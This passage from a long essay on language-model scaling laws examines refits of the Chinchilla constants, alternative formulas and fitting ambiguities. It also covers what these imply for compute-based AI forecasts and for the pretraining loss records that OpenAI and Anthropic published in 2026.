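Subtracting parameters in this way resembles the Kaplan team's omission of embeddings, and both raise the exponent. Exaggerating the differences between small and large models also raised it. The Chinchilla result is therefore robust to errors of the size that Schaeffer and colleagues found in its parameter counts, but not to every kind of counting error. Their tests also assume that the formula and the recovered losses are correct, so they cannot reveal a problem with either.

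### Biased parabolas

The equal-compute profiles avoid the five-constant fit, but they can still recommend the wrong amount of data. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from formulas with known constants, at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, and fitted a parabola to the loss curve at each budget. If α and β differ, the curve is lopsided and the lowest point of the parabola misses the true optimum. As long as the sampled model sizes are centred on the true optimum, the recommended amounts of data are wrong by the same factor at every budget, which leaves the exponent correct.

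With the rounded Chinchilla constants, this error is small. At 10^24 FLOP, the parabolas underestimated the optimal number of tokens by 0.3% when the sampled sizes covered a narrow range and by 5.1% when they covered a very wide one. But in a real experiment, researchers have to guess where to centre the range. If their guesses drift further from the optimum as budgets grow, the fitted exponent is wrong too. In simulations that combined such drift with α three times as large as β, the error in the number of tokens reached 35%.

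Czech and colleagues also extracted data from the published profiles for Meta's Llama 3 models and extrapolated to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the compute budget of the largest one. The parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. The team estimated that this would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. Most of the waste disappeared when they removed the runs that left a profile off-centre and the profiles that had no clear valley.

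For the Chinchilla data at Gopher's budget, the same filtering reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. These percentages are calculated as if the direct fit were correct, but the direct fit to the Chinchilla data may itself depend on a few extreme runs. The method is therefore safer for finding the exponent than for choosing a particular model's size, and only if the experiments are well centred.

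### A different formula

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape. It adds separate penalties for finite size and finite data, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In the runs they examined, extra text helped larger models more. They therefore propose

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

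When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The team fitted both versions to a published set of 404 runs called Farseer and to 134 runs of their own, then predicted the losses of held-out larger models and longer runs. On Farseer, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% for larger models and from 1.98% to 0.88% for longer runs. For the runs furthest beyond the fitted range in both model size and length, the error hardly changed on Farseer (2.46% against 2.31%). It fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on the team's own data, but that test had only three runs.

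The choice of formula can change extrapolations greatly. At 2×10^25 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest of the 404 Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. The new formula gives 20 to 40, as do two estimates that Videau and colleagues extrapolated from the slopes of the measured losses without assuming either formula. In the team's own runs, the best ratio under the new formula rises with compute instead of falling, so the correction doesn't always go in the same direction. They suggest this is partly because developers tune their training runs differently.

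On the Chinchilla data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate, so this evidence does not overturn the original fit within its own range. However, the evidence makes it risky to apply the formula far outside that range, or to assume that 20 tokens per parameter is best for every dataset and training recipe.

### Nearly equal fits that disagree

Even if the formula is right, the data may not determine its constants well enough for long extrapolations. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard Chinchilla fitting method to four datasets, including the runs that Epoch AI recovered. For each dataset, they searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, and compared predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed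 by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a model would need to reach a chosen loss.

Part of this spread comes from incomplete optimisation. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and a more thorough search usually narrowed the range. But better optimisation does not always solve the problem. In an artificial example with a simpler formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error whose implied compute differed by a factor of 75.

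These factors are the extremes among acceptable fits, so they do not measure how likely a large error is. They are large partly because the loss curve flattens as it approaches the floor, where a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A bootstrap that keeps only the best fit for each sample can miss this kind of uncertainty.

### What depends on the exponent alone

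How fast the best model size grows with compute depends only on the exponent a. Refits of the Chinchilla data give values of a between about 0.50 and 0.57, well below the Kaplan paper's 0.73. The case against that paper's advice therefore does not depend on the exact values of the other constants.

The best number of tokens per parameter at a given compute budget depends on A, B, α and β, but not on E, which adds the same amount to every loss and so doesn't move the optimum. The ratio changes with compute as C^(1−2a), so a small difference in a can produce a large difference in the ratio at large budgets. On the Farseer data, the two formulas correspond to exponents a of about 0.49 and 0.56, and the ratios they give differ about tenfold at 2×10^25 FLOP.

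Predicting a loss, or the compute needed to reach it, requires all five constants. The floor, E, is especially uncertain. On Farseer, changing the formula lowered E from 0.45 to 0.03, and Videau and colleagues caution that the runs are too small to distinguish a constant floor from a penalty that shrinks slowly.

The original and refitted Chinchilla constants give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. With the original constants, a developer who divides compute optimally needs about 1.7 times as much as Gopher used to reach a loss of 1.90 nats per token. With the refitted constants, the same loss takes about 37 times Gopher's compute. A loss of 1.80 would take roughly 120 times Gopher's compute under the original constants, but no amount of compute would reach it under the refitted ones, which put the minimum loss at 1.82.

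## What the revision means for compute-based forecasts

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster projects how much compute developers will use, applies a scaling law to turn that compute into a loss, and then judges what the loss means for capability. The Chinchilla paper changed the second step, and people soon disagreed about the consequences. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) lists eight consequences, some of which point to earlier dates for advanced AI and some possibly to later ones. The essay and the replies to it on LessWrong contain early versions of three views: that scaling laws deserve less trust, that compute-based forecasting still works with a small correction, and that data has become the scarce input.

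### Less trust outside the measured range

The commenter jacob_cannell told Nardo that the "main update is to undermine confidence in the generality and utility" of scaling laws. The history strongly supports this view. Developers widely accepted the Kaplan law and extended it to large budgets, even though Kaplan et al. had warned that it must eventually fail. Nardo adds that a mistaken law can make its own error harder to find. The Kaplan law discouraged training on more than about 300 billion tokens, so few developers did the training runs that would have revealed the mistake.

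If compute-based extrapolations are unreliable, the range of plausible dates should widen to include earlier dates as well as later ones. More than a year before June 2023, Chinchilla exceeded the MMLU score that forecasters had predicted for that date, using only as much compute as Gopher. Anyone who extrapolated from the undertrained models of 2021 would have expected slower progress than occurred.

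The same commenter argued that the existing recipe could not scale to artificial general intelligence, because language models need orders of magnitude more text than people do. That comparison shows that the recipe is inefficient, but not where it stops improving. The prediction is also hard to check now, because developers have added large-scale reinforcement learning to the recipe, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

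### What the wrong split cost

The opposing view is that developers who followed the Kaplan law wasted some compute, but that the error did little other damage. Nardo's first point was that language models could improve "imminently, without waiting for algorithmic innovation", because developers had been dividing their compute badly. If the waste was modest, a forecaster can simply correct for it.

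The constants that Epoch AI refitted to the Chinchilla data make it possible to price the waste. The loss above the floor is X = A/N^α + B/D^β. Putting the best N and D for each budget into this expression gives

X = 1,968 × (C/6)^(−0.178)

where the exponent is αβ/(α+β). Turning the equation around gives the least compute that could have reached the same loss:

C_best = 6 × (1,968/X)^5.61

The waste is the compute a model used divided by C_best, the compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. Gopher's size penalty is 0.050 nats and its data penalty is 0.132, so X is 0.182. The best split would reach that loss with 2.5×10^23 FLOP. Gopher used 5.0×10^23 FLOP (6 × N × D), about twice as much.

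| Allocation | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above floor | Least compute for that loss | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher as trained | 5.0×10^23 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.182 | 2.5×10^23 | 2.0× |
| Kaplan rule at Gopher's official budget | 5.8×10^23 | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.220 | 8.8×10^22 | 6.6× |
| Kaplan rule at 10^26 FLOP | 1.0×10^26 | 35 trillion | 480 billion | 0.121 | 2.5×10^24 | 39× |

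With the Kaplan paper's batch-size adjustment, the last two of these factors fall to about 3.4 and 17. With the original Chinchilla constants and no adjustment, the three factors are about 3, 11 and 90. In every version the waste grows with the budget, because tokens grow only as C^0.27 under the Kaplan rule. The data penalty therefore shrinks only as about C^−0.10, while the best split reduces the whole excess loss as C^−0.18.

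For the models that developers actually built, the waste was small compared with the growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 2 equals about six months of growth. Developers also never followed the Kaplan rule exactly. Nardo fitted trends to 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that parameters grew about 3.0-fold a year and tokens about 2.3-fold, which implies an allocation exponent of 0.57.

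A forecaster who relied on the Kaplan rule itself would have fared worse. A factor of 39 equals about 2.6 years of compute growth, and under the rule a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still have used less than half a trillion tokens. The error did little harm because DeepMind found it early. The calculation therefore supports both the compute-based method as a description of past models and jacob_cannell's distrust of long extrapolations.

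### Counting the correction as algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually separate growth in compute from algorithmic progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. A better split between parameters and data counts as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that adopting the Chinchilla law reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 for the frontier models of its time. It also estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so the correction was equivalent to roughly eight to sixteen months of progress at that rate.

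Gundlach and colleagues treat the switch as a gain that varies with scale. They take the Chinchilla law as true, assume that developers followed the Kaplan rule before it, and calculate how much compute the new rule saves at each budget. The saving is below tenfold over much of the range in use, and is 3.7-fold at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their reference budget for 2023. At that budget, the formula above gives 2.4 with the refitted constants and 3.0 with the original ones. They caution that nobody knows which recipe many developers were using.

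In their reconstruction, the innovations they count together made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The Chinchilla correction accounts for about 16% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from replacing an older type of network with transformers. Both gains grow with the compute budget. This is a problem for forecasts that multiply a compute trend by an independent efficiency trend, because a limit on compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms.

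Forecasts also depend on whether a correction like this can happen again. Nardo compared language models to a marathon runner with untied shoelaces, which stood for poor data efficiency that new algorithms might fix. An observer who is already impressed by the runner's time should expect a faster finish after learning about the laces, because the runner may tie them. The commenter Paradiddle objected that people know how to tie shoelaces but don't know how to produce research insights on demand. Matt Goldenberg pointed out that finding one large improvement is evidence that such improvements exist, but also leaves one fewer to find.

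Goldenberg's objection is stronger for the Chinchilla correction, because a developer who already divides compute well between model size and training data gains nothing more from it. A forecaster who fits an efficiency trend through 2022 and extends it assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries of similar value.

### Data as the scarce input

Under the 2020 exponents, the optimal amount of training text grows tenfold when compute grows about 5,000-fold, but under the 2022 revision, in which model size and data grow equally, compute only has to grow a hundredfold. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably ignore the supply of text. After 2022, forecasts had to allow that text might run out before money or chips.

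As an example, Nardo assumed a limit of 3.2 trillion usable tokens. On the historical trend, developers would have reached it in May 2025. If they had all switched to the Chinchilla ratio in 2022, they would have reached it in December 2023, and any further compute would have had to go into larger models. Under the refitted formula, the data penalty at 3.2 trillion tokens is 0.056 nats, so no model, however large, could bring the loss below 1.87, compared with a floor of 1.82 with unlimited data.

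Felix Hofstätter pointed out in a comment on the essay that if text runs out, progress will depend more on new ideas for using data efficiently, and their arrival is harder to predict than the growth of compute. Data scarcity would make forecast dates less certain and perhaps later.

The limit is less strict than the example suggests, because tokens are not all equally useful. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, while a tenfold gain was claimed for a newer, better filtered one. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers can also make data. The commenter ESRogs predicted in 2022 that they would get around the limit by generating text with models and filtering it. By December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer,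 Jared Kaplan, was listing synthetic data among the main uses of compute. To the extent that this works, a shortage of text increases the demand for compute, and a forecast can include the extra compute.

### Two forecasts that used scaling laws

The revision can move a forecast in either direction, depending on how the forecaster defines the target. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how large a model must be. A forecast of this kind also depends on how much data a model of that size requires.

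If a forecast fixes the model's size first, its compute estimate depends heavily on the rule for training data. For a model with a trillion parameters, the Kaplan allocation implies about 130 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies 20 trillion. Training on 20 trillion tokens takes about 150 times as much compute, so the forecast date would be later. This is the extreme case, and a brain-based forecast would shift that far only if its data requirement came from the Kaplan allocation.

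Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, starts from a model's loss. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge cannot tell within the length of a typical paper, the model is considered competent at science under the method, and therefore able to transform society.

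The method uses the Chinchilla formula to predict how far a model's loss, L, will be above the floor, E. If E is the unpredictability of human text, then L − E is the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gains for telling human text from the model's. Moving from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so the judge needs roughly 2.2/(L − E) tokens. Human judges need more, so the method multiplies this number by an assumed factor. It then combines the resulting compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's version gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033.

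Correcting the Chinchilla constants shortens the Direct Approach's timelines, according to Convergence Analysis. For example, for an ideal judge to need 100 tokens to tell a model's text from human text, the model's loss must be within 0.022 nats of the floor, E. With compute divided optimally, this takes about 1.9×10^30 FLOP under the original constants and 3.6×10^28 under the refitted ones, about 50 times less. The refitted floor is higher, so the loss has less far to fall, although a fixed loss such as 1.90 becomes harder to reach. The Direct Approach therefore depends heavily on E, which is uncertain.

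The method's other assumptions matter at least as much. Convergence Analysis found that the forecast dates are fairly sensitive to the human slowdown factor and to the length of text the model must sustain, and neither has a measured value. The method also extends the scaling law many orders of magnitude beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and the Kaplan law failed when it was extended beyond its own runs.

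### Why companies do not stop at 20 tokens per parameter

Nardo predicted that developers would adopt the Chinchilla ratio, but that ratio minimises only training compute. Generating or reading a token takes about 2N operations, so a model that handles T tokens over its lifetime uses about 6ND + 2NT operations, including training.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted formula predicts the same loss for a model half its size trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training the smaller model takes 30% more compute, an extra 1.8×10^23 FLOP, but running it saves 7×10^10 FLOP per token. A developer who expects the model to handle more than about 2.5 trillion tokens after training should therefore choose the smaller one, because it will use less compute overall.

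A developer who wants the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute, without regard to later use, would train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forecasters who use this ratio to infer a model's size or training data from its compute are likely to be far off when the model serves many customers.

### The loss records of 2026

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For years the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders could not see whether frontier models followed any scaling law. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards.

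The record covers the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times faster. The factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

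One explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, a model released around March 2026 combined two years of research, and the company had spare compute to scale up several times in quick succession. The steep segment would then be partly a one-time recovery. Anthropic's losses fit this explanation fairly well. They also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's losses had kept falling while OpenAI's were nearly flat.

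Measurement could also have shaped the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Unless the record is corrected for this, losses per token before and after the change are not comparable. According to the post, an artefact is unlikely to explain the pattern, and a change made in 2024 could not by itself produce a break in 2026. The small amount of held-out text is another weakness, as is the use of code, since a developer who adds more code to the training mix may lower this loss without improving predictions of other text as much.

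The remaining possibility is that research on pretraining really has sped up, which would matter most for forecasts. The record alone cannot separate these causes. Suppose that loss follows a scaling law and that better methods act like a multiplier m on compute:

L − E = K × (m × C)^(−γ)

The speed at which the loss falls over time is then

γ × (L − E) × (growth rate of C + growth rate of m)

A sevenfold faster fall could come from faster growth in compute, faster progress in methods, or both. The exponent γ and the floor E for OpenAI's code are also unknown. Almost any trend over time is compatible with almost any scaling law if compute and methods can vary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, therefore asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Even that plot would combine the effects of scale and better methods, unless the developer held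 the methods fixed.

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's losses and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

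These figures weaken the last step of a compute-based forecast, which predicts capability from loss. The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster but two capability indices showed no matching acceleration. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, which would let benchmark scores rise while loss barely changes.

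In his post, Kaplan also questions the starting point of such forecasts. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms account for most recent gains, so a training run's compute now indicates capability much less well than its loss does. A developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 paper and co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, often far less.

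Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A forecaster could therefore keep compute as the main input, but would have to count all the compute a company uses for research, which neither the Kaplan nor the Chinchilla law describes. McCandlish's disclosure gives only an upper limit for most of the models. Testing a scaling law would require the parameter count, token count and compute for each published loss.
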